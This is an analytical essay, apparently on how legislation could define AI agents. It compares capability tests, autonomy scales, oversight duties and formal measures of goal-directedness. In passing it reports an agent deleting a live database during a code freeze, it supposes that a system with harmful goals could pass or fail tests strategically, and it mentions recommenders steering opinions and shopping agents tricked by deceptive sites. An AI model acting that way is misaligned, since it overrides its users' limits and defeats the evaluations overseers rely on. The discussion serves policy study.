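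A legislature could leave these details to an agency, but the autodialer cases show why that is risky in the United States. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the FCC's interpretations of the telephone act do not bind federal courts. Vedder Price reports that courts and litigants have since struggled over how much deference to give those interpretations. A drafter who wants to limit "capable of" in a particular way should therefore write that limit into the statute.

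One possible wording covers what a system can do "with tools and permissions that it has, that its user can enable, or that it can obtain without human help". An inspector could check most of what the system has or its user can enable by examining the software, its settings and its accounts. Checking what the system can obtain without human help would require testing the whole system, with a model and scaffold at least as strong as the product's.

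## Does the degree of autonomy make a better test?

A capability test gives the same result whether an agent works alone all night or stops for permission before every step, but an autonomy test distinguishes the two cases. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without user involvement. The user can also be another AI agent, so an agent that interacts only with software may still have low autonomy if it keeps checking with that user.

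### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues propose a scale with five levels, each named after the user's role. Suppose someone wants headphones for under $100 and uses a shopping agent that has the same model, browser and stored card at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the purchase goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the search and picks the headphones. The agent compares two pairs on request and places the order when the user tells it to. |
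| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent checks prices while the user reads reviews, and the user can take over the browser at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads. It asks whether fast delivery matters more than price and revises its shortlist. The user can comment but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the headphones and fills the basket, then waits for a yes or no before paying. |
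| 5 | Observer | The agent chooses, orders and pays. The user can read a log and can switch the agent off, but cannot steer it. |

All five versions fall in the same class under NIST's external-state wording, because each can place an order, but they differ greatly for the user. A bad choice at level 4 takes a moment of the user's attention, while at level 5 the user either pays for the headphones or has to return them.

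The shopping agent among the six test systems pays without a final confirmation, which puts it above level 4. But it reaches level 5 only if the user can intervene solely with the off-switch. If it stops to ask for a password, or accepts a message changing the colour, it falls between the two. Each level bundles several features, such as who plans, who can take over and who approves, and products don't always combine them the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which applied the scale to 30 products, often had to give a range. It put ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval at checkout, at levels 2 to 4, and Perplexity's Comet browser, which proceeds without such approval, at levels 4 to 5.

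Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" based on the levels. A developer would give an independent body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent never operates above a stated level. The body would run its own tests and then certify a maximum level for that combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains a tool for editing a database will meet new situations in which it should ask for approval, and the earlier tests won't have checked whether it does.

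A certificate like this would help other companies predict how an unfamiliar agent is likely to behave, but it would be a poor guide to the agent's risks. An agent that does sums without supervision would need a level 5 certificate, while one that moves company funds after a single click of approval would need only level 4. Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that a level 4 agent that can earn money on its own after a simple approval poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that needs no approval.

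### How much the model controls

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025), uses a different scale. It grades how much of a program's course the model determines, and illustrates each level with a line or two of code.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Company document assistant; code-suggestion tool |
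| Router | Which of several fixed branches the program takes | A help desk that sorts messages into billing and technical support |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | An assistant that picks one search and its terms |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Web research assistant; shopping agent |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the program then runs | Coding agent |

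The shopping agent is a "multi-step agent" whether or not it waits for approval before paying, so this scale doesn't distinguish between levels 4 and 5 of the user-role scale. The coding agent is at the top of the table because the model writes code that the program runs, even if the user is closely involved and has to approve every command.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and going by the table, their argument covers ordinary coding agents that companies already sell. Elsewhere they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sandbox would probably not meet that definition, but a regulator would have to decide which constraints were enough.

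They also argue that risks to people increase as users give up control. Their evidence is a review of research, industry surveys, product marketing and news reports, which they sorted by the values at stake, such as safety and accuracy. They did not count harms at each level of autonomy. Their reasoning about errors is still convincing. When a model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, a mistake can spread through many steps before anyone sees it. For some values, such as assistance to the user, they found that greater autonomy brought benefits as well as risks.

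The same number or name can mean different things on different autonomy scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues on which only the top level is called an "agent". The "consultant" at level 2 of that scale is the AI, whereas the consultant at level 3 of the user-role scale is the user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) places agents that carry out tasks on command at level 1 and agents that only make suggestions at level 2, so a higher level can mean doing less. A statute that covered agents "at level 3 and above" would need to specify the scale.

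Car regulation is the usual precedent for such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five user roles, cites the numbered levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that regulation can be based on. But those levels cover only driving and take into account the conditions in which the car can drive itself, whereas a general-purpose agent might book a table in one session and rewrite a payroll system in the next.

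### Setting the goal and choosing the means

An agent can also be independent in some respects but not others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", which the user grants to the agent. The shopping agent's user chooses the product and the price limit, and the agent chooses the shops, the comparisons and the order of the steps.

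This distinction works better for the thermostat than user involvement does. A thermostat has no solution autonomy, because its maker fixed the only means it has, yet it seems highly autonomous when judged by user involvement, because it can run for years without anyone's attention. The company document assistant also has no solution autonomy, while the web research assistant has a good deal.

The line between goals and means is less clear when instructions are broad. If someone tells an agent to "keep the office supplied", it may decide that the office needs a new printer. Buying the printer is a means of carrying out the instruction, but the finance department might think the agent had set its own goal. The distinction identifies the person who gave the original instruction, which helps when assigning responsibility, but it doesn't measure how much that person left the agent to decide.

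Reed and colleagues focus on responsibility in their study of the EU AI Act and the regulation of online platforms, personal data and financial services. Regulators generally assume that the people who answer for an activity also control it. When an AI only analyses and presents information, a person still makes the final decision, so the AI's autonomy does not change regulatory responsibility. Suppose a bank's AI research assistant runs hundreds of searches unaided, and an adviser relies on its report to recommend an unsuitable fund. The bank is responsible, much as it would be if a junior analyst had written the report. The difficulty begins when the AI also carries out its decisions without approval, because the bank may then have to answer for actions it could not foresee or explain.

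This argument about who is responsible is sound, but it doesn't show that analysis is harmless. Reed and colleagues discuss an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, so the authority remained responsible, but the people whose debts it pursued still suffered serious and lasting harm.

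The argument also relies on effects. The web research assistant and the shopping agent both choose how to do their tasks and don't wait for approval between steps. But only the shopping agent puts a decision into effect, which is where Reed and colleagues think responsibility becomes hard to assign.

### Measuring autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used the company's models from late 2025 to early 2026. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' software, and about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's model Claude classified each tool call and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions. For privacy reasons, the researchers didn't read the records themselves.

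| What Claude found | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A human in the loop in some way | 73% |
| Human involvement in the simplest tasks | 87% |
| Human involvement in the most complex tasks | 67% |
| An irreversible action, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share of irreversible actions is small but amounts to roughly 8,000 tool calls in this sample alone. The share of actions that would pass NIST's test is probably much higher, since a change can be lasting without being irreversible.

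In the Claude Code sessions, autonomy changes while the product stays much the same. By default, users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

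The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy isn't just a by-product of capability.

These results describe tool calls in aggregate better than they describe any particular agent. Anthropic could not reliably link its customers' tool calls into sessions, see whether a person reviewed the work later, or tell real transactions from simulated ones. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and agents that make many small calls carried more weight in it than agents that make a few large ones. A regulator classifying one company's agent would need that company's records.

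### Measuring autonomy from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to classify agents without running them. They read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source scaffold. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Other settings show whether the agent can run arbitrary code, and whether that code runs in a sealed-off container or directly on the user's machine.

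Three researchers rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two of these, the available actions and the environment, concern impact. The other three concern oversight: how the agents' interactions are organised, whether a person takes part, and whether anyone can see what the agents are doing. On human involvement, seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating, meaning that the agents never consult the user.

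The raters' agreement is more informative than their ratings. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on actions. So they agreed much more about whether a program consults a person than about what it can do. This favors an autonomy test over tests of effect or capability, but not decisively. The sample had only ten applications, and eight of them received the top rating for actions, which tends to lower this statistic even when raters mostly agree.

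Even the setting for human involvement can mislead. An agent set to consult a person after every step may continue without one if its developer has added an automatic reply that is sent after a delay. Dream Team and GraphRAG each combine one sub-agent that involves a person with others that don't, yet the raters put the two applications at opposite ends of the scale. Cihon and colleagues also ask how to compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several searches. Counting approvals would not settle the comparison, because the answer depends on what each agent can do between approvals.

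Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses the interaction between agent and user, and propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls below a chosen success rate, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level.

This procedure doesn't quite measure autonomy as they define it. Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping agent that works without supervision and makes frequent mistakes. Its autonomy is high because it was designed to run alone. In the assisted evaluation, it would fail the first round and might receive a lower autonomy level because it performed better with help. The agents that most need supervision but don't get it could therefore look less autonomous than they are.

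### When the level changes with the settings

Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product's design, and is "not a fixed property of a model or system". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that the same product operated at level 1 in ordinary chat and at levels 3 to 5 on long research tasks. On business platforms, a customer may build an agent step by step at level 1 or 2, then set it to run at levels 3 to 5 whenever an email arrives. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but customers can turn this off. A classification made when such a product is sold could therefore soon be wrong.

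One solution is to record the variation. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as one of six aspects of an agent platform and allows a range of levels where common configurations differ. A range is more accurate than a single number, but a legal duty still has to start at some level within it.

A law could use the highest level of autonomy that the settings allow, as an autonomy certificate would. The developer can determine this level before release. Like a capability test, this test would be over-inclusive, because some customers will never turn the approvals off.

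Alternatively, the law could use the level that the deploying organisation has authorised. *Separating Capability from Permission* defines its levels by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the level separately for each class of task, according to what the system may do "without a human at the moment of action". E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent also refers to the time of the action. If levels were set by task, the shopping agent could have one level for comparing prices and another for paying. But only the deployer would know the levels, so the duty would have to fall on the deployer, not the company that built the agent.

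### Autonomy without effects

High autonomy doesn't imply large effects. Among the tool calls that Anthropic studied, routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A rule meant to address risk could therefore cover the system checks but not the chemical handling if it used an autonomy threshold.

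Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore use two scales. They adapt the five user roles to measure autonomy, and add five levels of "agency", meaning what a system can perceive and affect. At the lowest level of agency, a model works only with the text it receives. The next three levels allow, in turn, sandboxed tools, read-only access, and changes that are easy to undo. The highest level allows changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

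Their "Autonomous Monitor" scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. They classify it as read-only because it can't alter any official record, although the posted briefings might count as lasting changes under a strict reading of NIST's wording. Their "Supertool" can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a person triggers each step.

Safin and Balta also point out that approval doesn't make an action reversible. A payment is just as hard to recover whether the user clicked "yes" or the agent paid unprompted. Approval provides a chance to catch the mistake beforehand. They conclude that the more autonomy an agent has, the less it should be able to do, because fewer people are in a position to correct it. They offer this as a qualitative guide, but it explains why a regulator would want to know both levels. The entry requirements for *The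 2025 AI Agent Index* already include both autonomy of at least level 2 and write access to a computer.

### Is autonomy a matter of degree at all?

Osmond and Jego, who also criticise this point in their survey of official definitions, reject levels of autonomy altogether. In their view, a chatbot becomes an agent when a developer puts the model in a loop with tools, not gradually as people withdraw from the process. Placing chatbots and agents on one spectrum therefore hides a change of architecture.

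This is a fair criticism of official texts that describe every AI system as having some level of autonomy. It doesn't apply to the user-role scale, because Feng and colleagues hold the architecture constant and vary only the user's role. It doesn't refute the scale of Mitchell and colleagues either, because each of their levels is a change of architecture. In their sample code, the loop first appears at the "multi-step agent" level.

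Osmond and Jego also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a tool call. But a developer can require confirmation for payments and not for searches, or only for payments above $50, so autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. Whether a system has a loop may be a yes-or-no question, so the loop could determine whether the system is an agent, while the number and placement of confirmation steps could determine how autonomous it is.

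Their practical warning is stronger than their theory. If regulators reserved the term "agentic AI" for systems at level 4 or 5, they would exempt level 3 agents that already run in loops and use tools. For example, a deceptive website can still trick a shopping agent that consults its user about delivery times.

### What oversight duties need to know

The best argument for measuring autonomy is that many duties are about human involvement. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to maintain competent human oversight. To check this, an inspector has to find out what people do while the system runs. Neither a list of what an agent can change nor its score on a capability test contains that information. The two shopping agents at levels 4 and 5 have the same tools and model, so they can be distinguished only by how much the user is involved.

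However, if such a duty applies only at a certain level of autonomy, it can stop applying once a company complies. Suppose a law required human approval of payments for every agent at level 5. A company that complied would bring its agent down to level 4, where the law no longer applied, and could then argue that it was free to remove the approval step. Drafters can avoid this by requiring approval for payments whatever the agent's level, but then an effect triggers the duty and autonomy only determines whether the company has met it.

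Drafters would also have to decide what kind of involvement to require. Anthropic advises against mandating approval of every action, and favours asking whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. It sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its data do show that experienced users supervise this way. The user-role scale has no obvious place for these users. They turn off approvals, watch the work and stop it when it goes wrong, so they are no longer approvers, but they are not observers either, because an observer cannot change the agent's course. It would be more useful to check, as Reed and colleagues suggest, whether the people responsible can see what the system is doing, have the expertise to judge it, and have the authority and practical means to act.

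## Can goal-directedness serve as the test?

An autonomy level records how much a person is involved, but it leaves out what the system's behaviour is aimed at. Two shopping agents with the same tools and approval settings can differ in how persistently they look for a lower price. Many definitions, including the one in the international AI vocabulary, mention goals but rarely explain how to tell whether a system has a goal. Since 2022, researchers have proposed formal tests for this and tried some on language models.

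### Older definitions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions from computer science. The oldest comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which counts a thing as an agent if we can regard it as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. This definition doesn't require a goal, so thermostats and doorbells qualify. The textbook also describes a narrower class, rational agents. In its 2021 edition, quoted in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), a rational agent picks the action that it expects to do best on a performance measure.

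In 1996 Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to separate agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda" and whose actions affect what it senses later. The company document assistant doesn't fit, because it runs one search, gives one answer and stops. The web research assistant fits better, since each search determines what it reads next. The thermostat also meets the sensing condition, because the heating warms the air it then measures.

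The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoided the question of whether a system really has goals. According to his "intentional stance", we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, we can predict a chess program's next move more easily by looking for a good move than by tracing its code. But prediction alone can mislead us into attributing goals to objects that have none. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, the goal of stopping the water predicts its behaviour perfectly.

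### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the rock to argue for a different test. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

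The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). An experimenter changes one feature of this world, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its rule for choosing a direction has changed too.

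| Set-up | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse slips three times in four | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that switches to the left after either change seems to be choosing its direction to get the cheese. To rule out other explanations, the experimenter then stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. A mouse that was after the cheese should now stop adjusting to the cheese's location. The experimenter can also check whether the mouse cares about its position only as a way of reaching the cheese. If so, it should stop adjusting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

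Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the temperature falls, making the room even colder. The thermostat's rule hasn't changed, so it isn't an agent, however well it controlled the temperature in the past.

The answer changes if the test includes the process of designing the thermostat. Engineers who knew about the altered heater would have built a device that switched it on when the room was too warm, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, as an agent, because training in a different environment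 would produce different behaviour. The finished software generally doesn't count, because its policy no longer changes.

This is awkward for a legal definition. If the test includes the design process, nearly every engineered product becomes part of an agent, since the makers of a door lock would also have built it differently for a different door. If the test omits the design process, it might exclude most AI agents on the market, because their models usually have frozen parameters too.

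Language models make the test even harder to apply because they can receive new information as text. If a programmer tells a coding agent that the delete command now moves files to an archive, the agent may use the command more freely. This could be described as a new policy, or as the same fixed policy responding to a new input. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a human in ordinary language that an action's consequences have changed, and the same is true of a coding agent. But a short script that sorts shops by total price would also switch shops if one of them raised its delivery charge. To apply the test, someone must first decide what belongs to a system's policy and what counts as input.

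### Measuring the degree of goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal than by assuming it is acting at random. It is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) because the first prediction uses the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success at the goal, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum.

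For a single decision, the formula is:

*MEG = the maximum, over all values of β, of the average of [log pβ(a | s) − log(1/n)]*

Here *a* is the action the system took in situation *s*, *n* is the number of actions it could have taken, and *pβ(a | s)* is the probability of *a* under the goal-based prediction. β sets how reliably the predicted system pursues the goal. When β is zero, the predicted system acts at random. When β is high, it nearly always takes the best action, and when β is negative, it works against the goal. For a series of decisions, the score is the sum of the terms for each decision.

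Suppose a mouse on a floor without ice can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction also gives the mouse an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

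| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always runs towards it, because both are equally predictable from what happens to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign on the score could distinguish the two. Scores also grow with the number of decisions, which is a larger problem for a legal threshold. A mouse that made four such choices, each correct 80% of the time, would score 0.77, more than a mouse that made one choice and always got it right.

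The score also depends on how hard the goal is, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world from one square to four, even perfect behaviour scored lower.

The thermostat should get the highest possible MEG score for the goal of keeping a room at its set temperature, because it always takes the action that serves that goal. Yet it isn't an agent under the causal test. MEG measures how well a goal accounts for what a system does in its usual surroundings, while the causal test depends on what the system would do if those surroundings changed.

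### Experiments on language models

A low score can mean that a system isn't pursuing a goal or that it isn't very good at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

*goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)*

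Suppose two models each have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would produce towers of 15 cm on average, and both models average 16 cm. The first model measures blocks well enough that it could average 17 cm, so it scores 0.5 for goal-directedness. The second measures so poorly that 16 cm is the best it could average, so it scores 1. The less capable model is therefore rated more goal-directed, even though both build equally tall towers on average.

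Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. The models worked with three to five simulated blocks and could measure each one repeatedly, but every measurement contained random error. In one task, they had to build a tall tower. In others, they had to arrange the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the software randomly altered their actions or showed them irrelevant extracts from Wikipedia. The researchers also used simpler tasks to test separately how well each model could measure, compare arrangements and follow a building plan.

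Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what its abilities allowed.

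The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something more general than skill at one puzzle. But all the tasks involved blocks, and all eight models are now well behind the best available. The experiments also measured goal-directedness only toward the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring each block many times. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing a different goal effectively.

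*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers had the model navigate grids with walls. It chose a best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favouring certain layouts. When the route to the goal led through a locked door, it always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

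Arghal and colleagues then trained small classifiers to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the wrong moves must have fit the map by chance, since the model had only four moves to choose from. The classifiers could also predict the model's next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing, which is evidence of some planning. But simple changes to the internal activity didn't reliably change the model's moves, so the experiment doesn't establish that the map guided them.

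### Whether there is a fact to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measurement can be objective. One problem is how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. Another problem arises when two mice race for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

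Looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem, because a researcher still has to decide which goals to look for. But a measure can depend on people's choices and still be useful. A car's emissions depend on how someone drives it, so regulators prescribe the test drive. They could likewise prescribe a goal and an environment for testing AI systems. The result would show how strongly a system pursued that goal under those conditions, but not whether it is an agent.

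### Agency as several dimensions

Other researchers treat goals as one of several aspects of agency. Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination. To review literature with a search engine, in their example, the user has to type the queries, choose the papers and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic. They distinguish agency from autonomy, since many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but take only the actions their makers intended. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, adopted their four characteristics instead of choosing among existing definitions.

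In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree and see no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4. They assume that any agentic system can be modelled as having goals, and they count following instructions as a goal. On their account, requiring a goal would therefore exclude very few systems, and the goal's complexity matters more.

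| Account | Dimensions | Closest to an effect test |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification (achieving a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Directness of impact: affecting the world without a human in between |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | None directly |
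| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Efficacy: perceiving and causally affecting an environment |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goal complexity from 0, where a system has no goal and isn't an agent, to 5, where it can generate its own goals without limit. At level 1, an agent pursues a single goal fairly directly. At level 3, it can break a complex goal into smaller ones. The thermostat would probably be at level 1 and the web research assistant at level 3 or above, so the scale separates them even though both arguably have goals.

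Their efficacy dimension reintroduces effects by combining how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people.

| Impact on the environment | Simulated | Mediated by people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

This is more informative than a yes-or-no effect test, but the three kinds of environment leave out much of what current agents do. When a shopping agent pays by card, the payment is not simulated, no person has to carry it out, and the agent doesn't handle the "tangible objects" that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to describe a physical environment. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do mention an AI that executes market transactions worth millions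 of dollars as an example of large impact, so the omission is probably in the categories and not in the underlying idea.

More recent accounts also combine goals with other properties. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives four properties of agentic systems, including operation in open environments, and adds that agents' actions often have effects that are hard or impossible to undo. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a stricter minimum of five elements, among them "standing intent" and the ability to revise behaviour after feedback. A system that lacks any one of them isn't an agent in this sense, however capable it is.

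A strict list like this would be risky in a safety statute. A trading program that controls a large fund and follows one instruction, to sell when prices fall, could do enormous damage even though its goal is simple and its field is narrow. A law that required high levels of goal complexity and generality would miss it. A profile with a separate grade for each dimension avoids this problem, but the legislature would still have to decide which grades trigger which duties.

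### What an inspector would have to observe

An inspector can start an effect test before a product's release by examining its tools and permissions. A goal test requires experiments, in which the inspector has to name a possible goal, choose which actions and outcomes to record, and run the system repeatedly in an environment they control. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate MEG from records of past behaviour alone. The measure Everitt and colleagues use also requires a separate test of each ability the task calls for.

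The result can depend on which outcomes are measured. Suppose a company builds its shopping agent to favour one retailer's products. An inspector who measured only how well the agent found low prices might give it a poor score and conclude that it was barely goal-directed. If the inspector had also recorded which retailer made each sale, the score could have been close to the maximum. Kenton and colleagues describe a related problem with the causal test. If the model of the situation omits a system's ultimate goal, the test labels the means as the goal.

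Test results may also fail to apply to ordinary use. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if an early action takes them into different surroundings. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with harmful goals could behave well in a test, or fail it, if doing so served those goals.

Even an accurate goal-directedness score may not reflect how dangerous an agent is. When the Replit agent deleted the database during a freeze, it was pursuing its user's goal very badly. A threshold based on how well agents pursue their users' goals would be more likely to cover dependable agents than erratic ones. But a high score does not necessarily mean an agent is safe. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require limits on goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud.

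A legislature could instead reserve special rules for systems that set their own goals. Models can already choose goals when someone asks them to. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found that most of the five models tested either kept exploiting a single solution or performed surprisingly poorly, whereas people explored gradually and differed from one another. But the models chose goals because the task required it, so the study doesn't show that they already had goals of their own.

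Research on how people assign responsibility gives little support to a rule based on who set the goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

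| Who chose what | User's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User chose the goal; AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

The ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means, but little more when it also chose the goal. The ratings came from ordinary people reading short fictional stories, and courts consider many other factors. Still, they suggest that a rule limited to AI systems with their own goals would leave out many cases in which people see the AI as the main cause of the harm.

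### Planners without tools

A goal test can identify some systems that an effect test misses. Suppose a company asks a language model how to reduce its shipping costs. The model has no tools, but it writes a forty-step plan that employees carry out over several months. Because the model makes no tool calls, it falls outside NIST's external-state wording. Yet it may influence the company's decisions more than an agent that updates delivery dates in a spreadsheet. If someone told the model that a port had closed, it would probably choose a different route, which is the kind of adjustment the causal test is designed to detect.

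An inspector would have to measure the planner against an outcome such as shipping costs. MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If any goal is allowed, every system that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards producing those outputs.

A test based on goal-directedness still requires effects. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG is zero for any goal it can't influence. If the employees never read the plan, the planner can't be goal-directed towards lower shipping costs. The goal test drops the requirement that the effect last, and it allows the effect to pass through other people's decisions.

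Recommendation systems show why effects that pass through people can matter. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop these systems from steering users towards extreme views by rewarding the systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. If developers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommended content would change the predictions, and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, so it might still steer them. A test that counted only the effects tool calls had without a further human decision would miss this.

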